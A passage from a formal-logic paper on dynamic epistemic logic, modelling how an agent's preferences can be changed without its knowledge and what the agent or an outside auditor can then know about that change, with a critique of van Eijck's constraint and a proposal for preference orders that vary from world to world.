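In the mildest case, U knows that D changed A's preferences but not how. Suppose U has read that D retrained A to reduce its preference for a. The possible events are *reverse*, which puts b above a, and *level*, which makes A indifferent through the substitution {A ↦ G}. U cannot tell these two apart but knows that the event *nothing* did not occur. By the general axiom, U knows after the change whatever U knew beforehand would hold whichever of the two events occurred. So U knows that A no longer strictly prefers a, but not whether A strictly prefers b. An auditor can likewise learn a good deal from a complete list of the changes a developer might have made, but the auditor's list may be incomplete.

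If U only suspects a change, U also considers the event *nothing* possible, as in the four-world example. U then keeps only the knowledge about A that would survive either event. The links alone do not show how strong a suspicion is, so Girard and colleagues add a plausibility order. In their example, two people wrongly believe that it has not rained. One of them glances out of the window, sees somebody closing an umbrella, and changes her mind. The other cannot tell this event from nothing happening, but he finds it more plausible that nothing happened. He therefore still believes that it has not rained, and wrongly believes that she agrees. Similarly, U might not know whether D altered A but still believe that A prefers a.

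Finally, U may be sure that nothing happened. We then replace U's links by arrows, as we did for Bao's private information about the coin. From *change*, U's only arrow leads to *nothing*, and from *nothing* it leads back to *nothing*. Schlögl, Kuznets and Cignarale (2024), in *Consistent Update Synthesis via Privatized Beliefs*, use an event model of this shape for a private message that one agent receives while another believes that nothing has happened. The general axiom also holds for belief if we follow arrows instead of links:

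[E, change]B_U φ ↔ B_U[E, nothing]φ.

U's beliefs after the change are therefore the same as if nothing had happened. U believes that A still prefers a, which is now false. The event that really occurred does not appear on the right-hand side.

Even then, the model may not fully hide the change. Schlögl and colleagues point out that the standard approach usually takes the whole model to be common knowledge, following an argument by Artemov that agents need to know it to work out each other's beliefs. But if U knows the whole model, U knows that it contains a world where D has altered A and U is mistaken, which is hard to reconcile with U being sure that nothing happened. Schlögl and colleagues raise the same objection to plausibility models, which they say cannot represent truly private updates. They propose giving each agent's view its own part of the model, closed off from the others. Their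 method so far handles only the addition of beliefs and would need to be extended to cover a change of preferences.

Repeated changes also make these models large. In an example from Schlögl and colleagues, each further private message turns a model of N worlds into one of 2N − 1. They limit this growth by deleting the worlds that nobody can reach from the actual one, which does not affect what is true in the actual world. If D may alter A on each of ten nights, the two worlds we began with become 2,048. When U is sure every night that nothing happened, we can delete all but four, the two that result from what D really did and the two that result from ten nights without a change. We have to follow preference links as well as U's arrows here, or we would lose the worlds where A has a. When U suspects a change every night, we can't delete any worlds this way, because U's arrows from the actual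 world lead to all 1,024 possible histories.

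## Why a change hidden from its own subject breaks the standard model

So far A has always been able to tell *change* from *nothing*, even when U could not. Now suppose that D may alter A at night, and that in the morning A cannot tell whether anything happened. Van Eijck found that if we model this by giving A the link between the two events that U had before, we can end up with two conflicting instructions for the same order.

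### Conflicting instructions

His example has a single agent, who prefers not-p to p. One event reverses this preference, another changes nothing, and the agent cannot tell the two events apart. In our notation, the agent is A, not-p is "A has a" and p is "A has b", so A initially ranks w_a above w_b. In van Eijck's system, an agent can compare two worlds if and only if it cannot tell them apart. Since A can compare w_a and w_b, it does not know which option it has, unlike in the earlier example.

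The update produces four worlds. Two outcomes of the same event are easy to compare. (w_b, change) is better than (w_a, change), because *change* reverses the order, and (w_a, nothing) is better than (w_b, nothing), because *nothing* keeps it. Van Eijck asks whether a preference link should run from (w_b, change) to (w_a, nothing), which would make the second world at least as good as the first. There should be no link if we follow the instruction attached to *change*, under which b is better than a, but there should be one if we follow the instruction attached to *nothing*, under which a is better than b. Van Eijck concludes that the question has no answer, because each event produced one of the two worlds and we have no reason to follow one instruction rather than the other.

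We cannot leave the two worlds incomparable in van Eijck's system, because A could then tell (w_b, change) from (w_a, nothing) but could tell neither from (w_b, nothing). That is impossible if the worlds A cannot tell apart form the cells of a partition. Van Eijck proves that a preference order yields such cells only if two worlds are comparable whenever both are at least as good as a third, or both are at most as good as a third.

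### Van Eijck's constraint

To rule out such cases, van Eijck imposes a constraint on event models:

- If agent i cannot tell event e from event f, then e and f carry the same instruction for i's order.

Agents can still be unsure about changes in others. *Private Belief Revision* (Girard, Liu and Seligman, 2011) describes two people in a lab without windows. The radio reports rain, but the reception is so bad that Walter comes to believe the report without knowing it is true. Jesse is listening to his iPod and cannot tell this event from nothing happening. The constraint allows this because neither event changes Jesse's own order.

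But the constraint does not allow any agent to be unsure which change was made to its own order. After any event, all the events that A considers possible carry the same instruction for A, so A knows which instruction took effect. A may not know who made the change, which facts changed, or whether D also altered another agent. Van Eijck also derives from his axioms that agents know both what they believe and what they do not believe, and this still holds after the change.

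In *General Dynamic Dynamic Logic*, Girard and colleagues adopt the same constraint and extend it to changes in what an agent can tell apart. They explain it as the requirement that agents know when an action has affected their own psychological state. In the earlier talk, they had said, "Agents know which actions they are performing." This version is easier to accept, but it does not cover an agent that D alters overnight, because that agent is not performing any action.

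The constraint also excludes some harmless cases, because it depends on the events' instructions and not on their effects. Suppose A already ranks b strictly above a, and cannot tell whether somebody has suggested b to it. The suggestion ♯b would remove no links from A's order, so it would have the same effect as *nothing*. The constraint still rules out the model, because the two events carry different instructions.

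However, the constraint does not rule out all conflicts. Suppose D has tossed a coin that A has not seen, and A does not care how it landed. D then applies a single instruction to reverse A's order if the coin shows heads and keep it if the coin shows tails. There is only one event, so this satisfies the constraint. But A now has both a-worlds and b-worlds with heads, where the instruction reverses the order, and both kinds with tails, where it keeps the order. The question about mixed pairs comes back, with heads and tails in place of *change* and *nothing*. Van Eijck says that the instructions need further constraints, but leaves open which programs always produce a suitable order.

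### Forgetting without noticing

Two of van Eijck's examples concern memory loss. In the first, which he calls global amnesia, Jason Bourne forgets all his beliefs and everyone, including Bourne, is aware of it. Modelling this takes only one event, so it causes no trouble. In the second, which he calls "Alzheimer", an agent forgets everything and wrongly believes that nothing has happened, while the others know what happened. Van Eijck notes that the tempting model, which uses two connected events, would give the agent who forgets different instructions in each. The model therefore violates the constraint, and the result may be incoherent.

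The result can be coherent and still be wrong. Suppose a patient believes that her keys are in the drawer but cannot rule out that they are elsewhere. Let the event *forget* make the two possibilities equally plausible to her, and let *nothing* keep the drawer more plausible. She believes that nothing happened, so she ranks *nothing* above *forget*. Because van Eijck's rule compares events before worlds, every outcome of *nothing* is more plausible to her than every outcome of *forget*. The mixed pairs therefore cause no conflict, and the resulting plausibility order is coherent.

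Suppose that she did forget. The most plausible world is the one where nothing happened and the keys are in the drawer, so she still believes that they are in the drawer. *Forget* has not changed what she believes about her keys. She cannot tell the worlds where she forgot from the worlds where she did not, and a single plausibility order determines what she believes at all of them. The model therefore cannot give her different beliefs in the two cases, as we wanted it to.

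### Letting the starting world decide

For A, who has no reason to rank either event above the other, the conflict over mixed pairs remains. The obvious way out is to choose one of the two instructions by a rule. We could let the event at the starting world decide, so that a link runs from (w, e) to (v, f) if e's instruction makes v at least as good as w. Van Eijck and Wang, in *Propositional Dynamic Logic as a Logic of Belief Revision*, define the updated links in this way. They illustrate the rule with a change in one agent that another agent does not notice, but we can also apply it to a change that A itself does not notice. Leaving aside each world's link to itself, the calculation gives these links:

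| Starting world | Worlds at least as good, by the starting event's instruction |
|---|---|
| (w_b, change) | (w_b, nothing) |
| (w_a, change) | the other three |
| (w_b, nothing) | the other three |
| (w_a, nothing) | (w_a, change) |

This relation is not transitive:

1. (w_b, change) has a link to (w_b, nothing), because *change* leaves w_b at least as good as itself.
2. (w_b, nothing) has a link to (w_a, nothing), because *nothing* keeps a above b.
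3. (w_b, change) has no link to (w_a, nothing), because *change* puts b above a.

So the rule answers van Eijck's question, but what it produces is no longer a preference order.

Van Eijck and Wang do not require the basic links to be transitive. They derive the order in a second step, where a world counts as at least as good as another if one can reach it from the other by any number of links. This always gives a transitive relation, but here it gives the wrong one. From (w_b, change) we can go to (w_b, nothing), and from there to every other world. From (w_a, nothing) we can go to (w_a, change), and from there to every other world. All four worlds are therefore equally good. A has lost its preference between a and b, even if D left that preference alone, because A could not rule out that D had reversed it.

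One of van Eijck and Wang's axioms also fails in this case. Their language can describe backward as well as forward steps along links. Under their definition, the instruction attached to *nothing* determines whether there is a link from (w_a, nothing) to (w_b, change), and here there is none. But the axiom for backward steps from (w_b, change) uses the instruction attached to *change*, which implies that the link exists. The mismatch disappears if both events carry the same instruction for A, as van Eijck's constraint requires.

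The talk by Girard and colleagues uses A's initial order when both the world and the event differ. This rule links (w_b, change) to (w_a, nothing), because A originally ranked a above b. There is also a link from (w_a, nothing) to (w_a, change), since both have the same old world. But there is no link from (w_b, change) to (w_a, change), so transitivity fails again. The rule avoids this problem in their own system only because they exclude such events.

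### The premise to give up

No rule for mixed pairs could have helped, because we can derive a contradiction without deciding how to compare them. It takes four premises:

1. After the event, A has one preference order for the whole model, and this order is transitive.
2. Both instructions take effect. A ranks b strictly above a among the outcomes of *change*, and a strictly above b among the outcomes of *nothing*.
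3. A cannot tell *change* from *nothing*.
4. If A cannot tell two events apart, it finds the same old world equally good after either of them.

The third and fourth premises imply that (w_b, nothing) is at least as good as (w_b, change). The second implies that (w_a, nothing) is at least as good as (w_b, nothing). The third and fourth also imply that (w_a, change) is at least as good as (w_a, nothing). Since the order is transitive, (w_a, change) must be at least as good as (w_b, change), which contradicts the second premise, because that premise makes (w_a, change) strictly worse.

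Van Eijck's constraint drops the third premise whenever the second is true, which avoids the contradiction by excluding the case we wanted to describe. Van Eijck and Wang's second step drops the second premise, since A ends up indifferent whatever D did.

The fourth premise is easier to doubt. A might rank one event above the other, though we have seen no reason why it should, or it might find outcomes of different events incomparable. Van Eijck's definition of knowledge rules out incomparability, but it is possible if we keep a separate relation for knowledge, as we did when the change was hidden from U. If we give A the same links as U in the four-world model from that case, where everybody knows that A has b, then A cannot tell (w_b, change), where no a-world is at least as good as its own, from (w_b, nothing), where one is. So A does not know whether it still finds a at least as good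 as b, and there is no contradiction.

This may be enough if we only want to say A is uncertain of its preferences, but it leaves out comparisons that A could well make. Suppose D did reverse A's order, so that A now prefers b to a, and A does not care about the alteration as such. A should then rank b after the alteration above a without one. If D had left A alone, A would have ranked the same two outcomes the other way round. A single order cannot contain both rankings, so this proposal leaves both out.

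We should therefore give up the first premise. Both rankings are reasonable, but A has them at different worlds. World-relative preferences give A a separate order at each world, so we don't have to choose between the rankings. The link from (w_b, change) to (w_a, nothing) is missing from A's order at the first world but present in its order at the second. The contradiction disappears because it depended on combining steps from different orders.

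### Is the constraint true of agents?

One could still defend van Eijck's constraint as a truth about agents. Suppose A knows how it ranks a and b now, and remembers that it ranked a higher yesterday. By comparing the two rankings, A can work out whether something has reversed its preference. It can therefore tell *change* from *nothing*, and a modeller who links the two events for A has misdescribed A. Product update already assumes the memory this argument needs, because agents never lose the ability to tell apart worlds that they could tell apart before. It is also not absurd to suppose that A knows its present ranking, since people usually find out which of two things they prefer by considering the things themselves, without needing to know how they came to prefer it.

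The best reason to regard the constraint as a by-product of the notation is that it depends on how we represent preferences, and a truth about agents should not. Earlier we used the atom g for "A prefers a to b" and let *change* make g false. In that model we can link *change* and *nothing* for A, and A then does not know whether g is true. Van Eijck's event models also allow events to change facts, and he places no corresponding constraint on those changes. So in his system A can fail to notice a change in its preferences if we represent them by an atom, but not if we represent them by an order.

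A defender might reply that g is only a letter, whereas an order determines how A compares its options, and that A must be aware of how it compares them. This may be right, but it is an additional claim about introspection, and van Eijck does not argue for it. He introduces the constraint to ensure that the result of an update is well defined.

Van Eijck's constraint fits a pattern described in van Benthem's *Dynamic logic for belief revision* (2007), where updates have to preserve whatever conditions we impose on models. Ordinary product update always preserves transitivity, but it can destroy the property that any two worlds are comparable. If each event carries a different instruction, an update can destroy transitivity too. We then have to restrict either the events or the models. Van Eijck restricts the events, but he also asks whether to change the conditions on the models. *Dynamic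 Logics of Belief Change* (van Benthem and Smets 2015) likewise calls the usual conditions on plausibility orders useful but says they can be relaxed. It still gives each agent a single order, however, and relaxing the conditions on that order does not by itself allow it to vary from world to world.

For settings where agents ought to know their own preferences, van Benthem and Liu propose that an upgrade should remove similar links at worlds the agent cannot tell apart. This resembles van Eijck's constraint, but it is optional.

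On balance, the constraint looks like a by-product of the notation. The argument from introspection and memory shows that an agent with both would notice a reversal of its preferences. But van Eijck's own patient, who forgets everything and believes nothing has happened, lacks both. A logic of hidden change should be able to describe her. If we think A knows its own preferences, we can add this as an assumption about A.

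## Letting preferences differ from world to world

We can describe a change hidden from A by recording A's preferences in the atom g, "A prefers a to b", and letting events change facts. Alternatively, we can keep preference orders and give A a separate order at each world. This takes more work, but it lets A compare outcomes that have no atom.

### Preferences as facts

An event that changes facts has a postcondition as well as a precondition. *Semantic results for ontic and epistemic change* defines the postcondition of e as a function post(e) that assigns a formula to each atom. The truth value of this formula before the event becomes the truth value of the atom afterwards:

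- p is true at (w, e) if and only if post(e)(p) is true at w.

If e does not affect p, then post(e)(p) is p itself. The clause replaces the one that copied every atom, and the rest of product update stays the same. The reduction axiom for atoms becomes

[E, e]p ↔ (pre(e) → post(e)(p)),

where Baltag and colleagues had p instead of post(e)(p). The axiom for knowledge needs no revision.

In our example, g is true at the single initial world and *change* makes it false, so post(change)(g) is ⊥, a formula that is always false. Suppose D can tell *change* from *nothing* but A cannot.

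Since both events can occur anywhere, the axioms give:

1. [E, change]K_A g
2. ↔ K_A[E, change]g ∧ K_A[E, nothing]g, by the axiom for knowledge
3. ↔ K_A ⊥ ∧ K_A g, by the axiom for atoms

Nobody can know a falsehood, so K_A ⊥ is false, and A does not know after the change that it prefers a. Similar steps reduce [E, change]K_A ¬g to K_A ¬g, which is also false, because g was true at the start. For D the conjunction has only one part, and [E, change]K_D ¬g reduces to K_D ⊤, where ⊤ is always true. So D knows that A no longer prefers a. Van Eijck's question about mixed pairs does not come up, because g has one truth value at each world and A does not have to rank the worlds.

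A postcondition can also depend on the old value of an atom. In one example from *Semantic results for ontic and epistemic change*, Bill turns a coin over without looking at it, so the event replaces "heads" by "not heads". Similarly, D could reverse A's preference without knowing what it was, using an event that replaces g by ¬g. D would then know that the preference had changed but not what it had become. The paper proves that we can always replace such postconditions with ones that only make atoms true or false. Here we would split the reversal into two events, one with precondition g that makes g false and one with precondition ¬g that makes g true.

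The paper also proves that, in a finite model, every consistent formula has an event that can make it true. For instance, there is an event after which A prefers b, and D knows this but A does not. The logic of events does not rule out such a state, so anyone who thinks real agents cannot be in it needs an extra assumption about agents.

If there are more than two options, we need an atom for every pair, and A's preferences can then become incoherent. Suppose A ranks a above b and b above c, and an event reverses only the comparison between a and c. A now ranks a above b, b above c, and c above a. The definition of an event allows this, so the modeller has to choose postconditions that always produce a ranking. Changing several atoms in one event can also matter. According to *Semantic results for ontic and epistemic change*, any single event has the same effect as some sequence of events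 that each change one atom. But if we reverse A's whole ranking one atom at a time, starting with the comparison between a and c, A's preferences pass through the same cycle.

### Voters and their rankings

van Ditmarsch, Lang and Saffidine (2013), in *Strategic voting and the logic of knowledge*, use atoms of this kind to study elections. Each state in their models has a ranking of the candidates for each voter, and these rankings can differ between states that a voter cannot tell apart.

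In one example from van Ditmarsch and colleagues, two voters choose between a, b, c and d. The candidate with more votes wins, and ties are broken in the order b, a, c, d. The second voter ranks d first, then c, b and a. He does not know whether the first voter has the same ranking or ranks a first and d last. If he votes for d and she votes for a, then a wins the tie, which is the worst result for him. If he votes for b, then b wins whatever she does. Voters are assumed to choose the vote whose worst possible result is best for them, so he votes for b. If she does rank d first, she has a reason to tell him so, because then they can both vote for d.

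The second voter knows his own ranking here, but the definition of the models does not require this. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues note that their framework also covers a voter who has not made up his mind. Their definition of an equilibrium does require voters to know their own rankings, because a voter who does not may be unable to say which result is worst for her. If the first voter could not tell which of her two possible rankings she had, a victory for candidate *a* might be the best result for her or the worst.

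No event in these elections changes a voter's true ranking. Events either reveal rankings or record votes, and a separate set of atoms represents the recorded votes. But we could change the true rankings with postconditions, the same way we changed g.

van Ditmarsch and colleagues also use these rankings of candidates to rank the states. A voter prefers state s to state t if the voter prefers the candidate who would win in s to the one who would win in t, assuming that everybody votes sincerely. But if the voter's own ranking differs between s and t, this definition leaves open which ranking to use. Van Eijck's question has come back. We can answer it by always using the ranking that the voter has at the state where the voter actually is, which may be neither s nor t.

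### A preference order at every world

We therefore replace A's single order with a family of orders. In a model with world-relative preferences, each agent i has a preference order ⪯ᵢ[w] for every world w. We read u ⪯ᵢ[w] v as "by i's preferences at w, v is at least as good as u". The formula ⟨pref⟩ᵢφ is now true at w if φ is true at some world v with w ⪯ᵢ[w] v.

An ordinary epistemic preference model is the special case in which ⪯ᵢ[w] is the same at every w, so all agents know each other's rankings, whatever else they are unsure about. Azimipour and Naumov (2021) use models of this kind in *If You're Happy, Then You Know It*. They define an agent as happy about φ if it knows φ, it ranks every φ world above every not-φ world, and φ is not true everywhere. In their example, Sanaz posts a gift to Pavel and he posts a thank-you note back, but either may get lost. If the note gets lost, Sanaz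 does not know whether Pavel is happy about the gift, because for all she knows the gift never arrived. She must still know whether he likes gifts, because his ranking is the same at every world.

Their definition also implies that anyone who is happy knows it, as the title suggests. This can fail when preference orders are world-relative. If Pavel prefers receiving the gift to not receiving it in the actual world, but not in another world that he cannot distinguish from the actual one, he is happy about the gift without knowing that he is.

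We can build an update for these models from standard parts: product update for the worlds and the knowledge links, and van Eijck's substitutions for the orders. To find i's order at (w, e), take the program that e's substitution assigns to i and apply it to ⪯ᵢ[w]. That is, each step R_i in the program follows ⪯ᵢ[w], whichever world the step starts from. Let Nᵢ(w, e) be the resulting relation between the old worlds. Then compare pairs by their old worlds:

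- (v, f) ⪯ᵢ[w, e] (u, h) if and only if Nᵢ(w, e) links v to u.

This is a preference order whenever Nᵢ(w, e) is one, because it ranks each pair where Nᵢ(w, e) ranks its old world. The rule assumes that the agent cares about outcomes but not about how they came about, so two pairs with the same old world are equally good, whatever their events. If A resented the alteration itself, A's order would have to depend on events too.

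We now return to the case where everyone knows that A has b and would rather have a, and *change* puts b worlds above the rest. This time A cannot tell *change* from *nothing*.

| World | A's ranking there | A cannot tell it from | Is some a-world at least as good for A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (w_b, change) | both b-worlds above both a-worlds | (w_b, nothing) | no |
| (w_b, nothing) | both a-worlds above both b-worlds | (w_b, change) | yes |
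| (w_a, change) | both b-worlds above both a-worlds | (w_a, nothing) | yes, this one |
| (w_a, nothing) | both a-worlds above both b-worlds | (w_a, change) | yes, this one |

At each of the four worlds, A has a coherent ranking of all four, including mixed pairs. A cannot tell (w_b, change) from (w_b, nothing), so it does not know which of these rankings it has. We get the same result with the atom g if we make g true at the worlds where A ranks the a-worlds higher.

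### When self-knowledge survives

An agent knows its own ranking if the ranking is the same at every world it considers possible. So let us say that i has preference introspection if

- whenever w ∼ᵢ v, the orders ⪯ᵢ[w] and ⪯ᵢ[v] are the same.

An agent with this property knows, for example, whether it ranks every b-world above every a-world. Unlike van Benthem and Liu's condition for introspection, this property does not force agents to be indifferent between worlds they cannot tell apart. The sleeper who cannot tell whether it is asleep can rank sleeping above waking at both worlds, and then it knows that it has this ranking. It may still not know whether ⟨pref⟩φ is true when φ is "awake", because that also depends on which world it is in.

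Now suppose that i has preference introspection in M, and that any two events i cannot tell apart change its order in the same way, meaning that they produce the same result whenever we apply them to the same order. Then i also has preference introspection in the updated model. The proof is short:

1. Take two worlds (w, e) and (v, f) that i cannot tell apart. By product update, w ∼ᵢ v and e ∼ᵢ f.
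2. Since i had introspection before the event, ⪯ᵢ[w] and ⪯ᵢ[v] are the same order.
3. Since e and f change this order in the same way, Nᵢ(w, e) and Nᵢ(v, f) are the same relation.
4. The orders at (w, e) and (v, f) rank all pairs by this relation, so they are the same too.

In most cases, van Eijck's constraint guarantees what step 3 needs. With world-relative orders, we no longer need the constraint to make the updated order well defined, but it now serves as a condition under which agents continue to know their own preferences.

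An exception can arise when an instruction refers to another agent's order, as {A ↦ R_D} does. Suppose everyone observes this event, but A does not know what D prefers. A's new order at each world is D's order there, which varies between worlds that A cannot tell apart. So A knows that it now shares D's preferences without knowing what they are, even though there was only one event and one instruction. Step 3 fails because the result depends on D's order as well as A's. To exclude such cases, we can require that the instruction for i use no order except i's own.

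World-relative orders also resolve the case of the unseen coin, where D reversed A's preference if the coin showed heads and kept it if it showed tails. A single instruction that tests the worlds being compared would give A a preference that depends on the coin, such as wanting b if it shows heads and a if it shows tails, and A could know it had this preference. But in D's case, the coin determined which preference A got. We represent this by two events, one with the precondition "heads" that reverses the order, and one with the precondition "tails" that keeps it. A cannot tell these events apart, and they carry different instructions, so van Eijck's constraint now identifies the case as one where A may lose track of its preferences.

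A partial converse holds. Suppose that A has introspection both before and after the update, and that it cannot tell e from f. If e can occur at w, f can occur at v, and A cannot tell w from v, then A cannot tell (w, e) from (v, f) either, so it must have the same order at both. So e and f had the same effect on A's old order, at least among the worlds that remain after the update. They may still carry different instructions, as ♯b and *nothing* did for an agent who already ranked b strictly above a. If A always knows which of e and f is possible, nothing follows about them.

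The converse becomes stronger if we want introspection to survive in every model where it held before. If e and f can occur anywhere and A cannot tell them apart, they must have the same effect on any order that A could have in such a model. Otherwise we could choose a world w where their effects differ, and A would have different orders at (w, e) and (w, f) but could not tell these worlds apart. This condition is nearly van Eijck's constraint, but it compares the effects of events instead of their instructions. It makes precise the earlier argument that an agent with introspection and a good memory would notice a reversal of its preferences. If A knows its ranking before and after, and both *change* and *nothing* were possible, then A must be able to tell these two events apart.

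An update can also create introspection. In the two-option example, suppose A does not know which option it prefers. If D then puts b above a and A observes this, A knows its new ranking, whatever the old one was.

### What each format costs

Treating preferences as facts requires listing in advance every comparison that may matter. With ten options and no ties, this takes 45 atoms for each agent. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues concede that their models, which list the possible combinations of rankings one by one, take up more space than the alternatives. Four candidates can be ranked in 24 ways, so two voters have 576 possible combinations. With infinitely many options the list is infinite, but *Semantic results for ontic and epistemic change* lets an event change only finitely many atoms. If amounts of money had no upper limit, no event could reverse a preference for more money over less.

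A list can also leave out comparisons that arise later. If the only atom is "A prefers a to b", we cannot say whether A would rather have b after an alteration than a without one. World-relative orders include this comparison because they rank all the worlds that the update produces.

With world-relative orders, the difficulty lies in the reduction axioms. If event e carries the suggestion ♯φ for agent i, the axiom for preference is still simple:

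⟨E, e⟩⟨pref⟩ᵢψ ↔ pre(e) ∧ ((¬φ ∧ ⟨pref⟩ᵢχ) ∨ ⟨pref⟩ᵢ(φ ∧ χ)).

Here χ is the disjunction of ⟨E, f⟩ψ over all the events f in the model, including those that i can distinguish from e, because i compares outcomes of different events. The axiom works because ♯φ follows only one preference link, which starts at w, so ⟨pref⟩ᵢ, evaluated at w, uses the right order. The same is true of the operation that puts b worlds above the rest.

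It is not true of a program that follows preference links repeatedly, such as R_A; R_A, which takes two steps in succession. A's order at each world is transitive and reflexive, so two steps lead to exactly the same worlds as one, and replacing R_A with R_A; R_A should change nothing. But suppose we express R_A; R_A by ⟨pref⟩_A⟨pref⟩_A and start from (w_b, change) in the table. The first step can take us to (w_b, nothing), which is equally good. The second then uses A's order at (w_b, nothing), where a is better than b, and takes us to (w_a, nothing). We would conclude that a is at least as good as b for an agent that strictly prefers b. This is the failure of transitivity that we found when we let the starting world decide how to compare mixed pairs, and it shows why the whole calculation has to use the order at the starting world.

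Van Eijck's program for accepting p, which adds links and then repeats them until the order is transitive, has this problem too. We can still calculate its result from the definition of the update, since that definition keeps w fixed. But to write a reduction axiom for it, we would need a richer language that can name the starting world and refer back to it after several steps.

### Orders over histories and orders within cells

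Some other logics may seem better suited to hidden change, because they represent the past explicitly. *A History Based Logic for Dynamic Preference Updates* (Başkent and McCusker, 2019) replaces worlds with histories, which are sequences of events. An agent observes only some of the events and cannot tell two histories apart if it has observed the same events in both. This fits the case where D alters A at night, because A would observe the same events whether or not D had altered it.

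However, Başkent and McCusker give each agent one order that compares whole histories. They show that an agent's preferences do not change over time within a model, so any change has to come from an update of the model. They apply this to the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. When a child gives in, an update deletes the link that made waiting the better choice. This update deletes links as ♯φ does, and its knowledge axiom is the same as before, so all agents observe it. We could instead include the alteration in the histories, where A might miss it. But A would still have a single order, and if A did not care about the alteration as such, we would get the same contradiction for histories as for pairs of worlds and events.

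Başkent and McCusker also describe a 2016 proposal by Anderson and others that gives each agent a set of orders. It deals with cases such as a new policy, where it is uncertain how far people will adjust their preferences to comply. The proposal has a semantics but no proof system. A set of orders can represent that A might have any of several rankings, but it does not by itself connect each ranking with the circumstances in which A has it. We need that connection to say that A prefers b exactly if D altered it.

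Lorini's (2021) *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change* comes closer to world-relative orders. Each agent has an order of desirability that compares two worlds if and only if the agent cannot tell them apart. A's order therefore splits into separate parts, one for each cell of worlds that A cannot distinguish. It can rank b above a in one cell and a above b in another, so A's preferences are in effect world-relative. If U cannot tell these cells apart, U does not know what A wants. But A always knows what it wants, because its desires depend only on the cell it is in.

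The restriction to cells causes a problem when A knows that it has b. Its cell then contains no a-worlds, and Lorini's two tests for preference give opposite results. His optimistic test counts b as at least as good as a if, for every a-world that A considers possible, there is a b-world at least as desirable. With no a-worlds, b passes trivially and a fails the reverse test, so A strictly prefers b. His pessimistic test counts b as at least as good as a if, for every b-world, there is an a-world that is no more desirable. Now b fails and a passes the reverse test trivially, so A strictly prefers a. Neither result depends on what A likes. The four-world model avoids this problem because A also ranks worlds that it knows are not actual.

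Lorini's models do allow desires to change. In his example, two vehicles meet at a crossroads, and each strongly desires not to lose time. One then learns that the other is an ambulance, and its desires change so that, within each cell, every world in which the ambulance loses no time ranks above every world in which the ambulance loses time. The first vehicle still desires not to lose time, but no longer strongly, since it would rather wait than hold up the ambulance.

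Lorini assumes that everybody observes such changes, but says that event models could easily relax this assumption. That seems right for changes hidden from other agents, since the agent whose preferences change can still tell the events apart and the outcomes fall into different cells. If D's alteration is hidden from A itself, however, (w_b, change) and (w_b, nothing) belong to the same cell, so A would desire exactly the same things whether or not D had altered it.

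## What an agent can know about a change in its own preferences

If D alters A overnight so that A prefers b instead of a, A might know four things in the morning: that something altered its preferences, which option it prefers now, that it used to prefer the other one, and who was responsible. A can know some of these without knowing the others.

### Four kinds of self-knowledge

Suppose A preferred either a or b yesterday, and then one of three events occurred. *Put-a* places a on top of A's preferences, *put-b* places b on top, and *nothing* leaves them alone. We count *put-a* and *put-b* as alterations even if they change nothing, as when D puts b on top for an agent that already prefers b. The two possible preferences and three possible events give six possible worlds. Suppose the actual world is (a, *put-b*), where A preferred a and D then put b on top. What A knows depends on which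 other worlds it cannot tell from this one.

| A cannot tell (a, put-b) from | Does A know that something altered it? | Does A know that it now prefers b? | Does A know that its preference is different? |
|---|---|---|---|
| no other world | yes | yes | yes |
| (a, put-a) | yes | no | no |
| (b, nothing) | no | yes | no |
| (b, put-b) | yes | yes | no |
| (b, put-a) | yes | no | yes |
| (a, nothing) | no | no | no |

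Product update can produce every row, given suitable preconditions. For (b, put-a), suppose A did not know yesterday which option it preferred, and D reversed whatever preference it had. For (b, nothing), suppose again that A did not know, and D made sure A would prefer b, altering A only if it did not already prefer b.

The table contains no case where A knows that its preference is different without also knowing that something altered it, and no such case is possible. Product update copies every fact that no event changes, so A's preference differs from yesterday's only at worlds where an alteration occurred. If it differs at every world A considers possible, then an alteration occurred at all of them, so A knows that one occurred.

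We can represent who was responsible by splitting *put-b* into two events with the same precondition and effect, one carried out by D and the other by an intruder. If A cannot tell these events apart, it may know everything in the table's first row without knowing who was responsible. If A knows that D altered it, then A knows that something did, but it need not know how D altered it or whether the alteration made any difference.

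The language used so far cannot express that a preference is *different* from what it was, because g describes only the present. We can add a second atom, h, for "A preferred a yesterday", and give each of the three events a postcondition that sets h to the old value of g. A's preference is then different if exactly one of g and h is true. *Logics of Temporal-Epistemic Actions* (2014) instead adds an operator [Y], for "yesterday", to dynamic epistemic logic. It needs no matching operator for "tomorrow", since [E, e] already describes what is true after an event. Liu suggests operators that look back along particular events, which would also let us express that D altered A.

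Most people would expect A to have known yesterday that it preferred a, and to remember this. If so, the only worlds A could confuse with the actual one are (a, put-a) and (a, nothing), and the table shows that in these cases A knows its present preference if and only if it knows that this preference has changed. With more than two options, A can know that its preference has changed without knowing its present preference, though the converse still holds. For example, three options have six possible rankings without ties, so A might know that it has lost its old ranking but not which of the other five it has now.

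The rows for (a, nothing) and (b, nothing) both describe hidden changes, because in each one A considers it possible that nothing happened. In the (a, nothing) row, A remembers what it used to prefer but cannot tell what it prefers now. A does know its present preference in the (b, nothing) row, but cannot tell whether it ever had a different one. An auditor who asked A about its present preference would therefore get an accurate answer only in the (b, nothing) case.

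### A suggestion that everyone hears

An agent can also lose self-knowledge through an event that it fully observes, as the sleeper did in van Benthem and Liu's example on hearing that waking life is not so bad. Beforehand it knew ⟨pref⟩asleep, that some sleeping world is at least as good as its own. The reduction axioms tell us when it still knows this afterwards:

1. [♯awake]K⟨pref⟩asleep
2. ↔ K[♯awake]⟨pref⟩asleep, by the axiom for knowledge
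3. ↔ K((¬awake ∧ ⟨pref⟩asleep) ∨ ⟨pref⟩(awake ∧ asleep)), by the axiom for preference
4. ↔ K asleep

The last step holds because no world is both waking and sleeping, and ⟨pref⟩asleep is true at every sleeping world. So the agent keeps this knowledge only if it already knew it was asleep, which it did not.

The agent in this example still knows that somebody made the suggestion. It also knows its own ranking, in the sense of the previous section, because its order is the same at both worlds (it can no longer compare sleeping with waking). But it does not know how its present situation compares with the alternative, because it does not know what its present situation is. Van Benthem and Liu instead say that the agent prefers being awake at the waking world and being asleep at the sleeping world, so on their reading it no longer knows what it prefers.

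In the unseen coin example, D reversed A's preference if the coin showed heads and kept it if it showed tails. Even if A knew this rule in advance, it could not tell afterwards which ranking it had, so it clearly lost knowledge of its own preference.

This differs from an alteration that A failed to observe. In the coin case, A could work out its new ranking from a complete description of how things stood before the event, because that would include how the coin landed. Such a description would not help A tell (a, put-b) from (a, nothing), since these two worlds have the same past and differ only in what happened next. So in the coin case A needs to learn more about the circumstances in which D acted, while in the unobserved case it needs a record of what D did.
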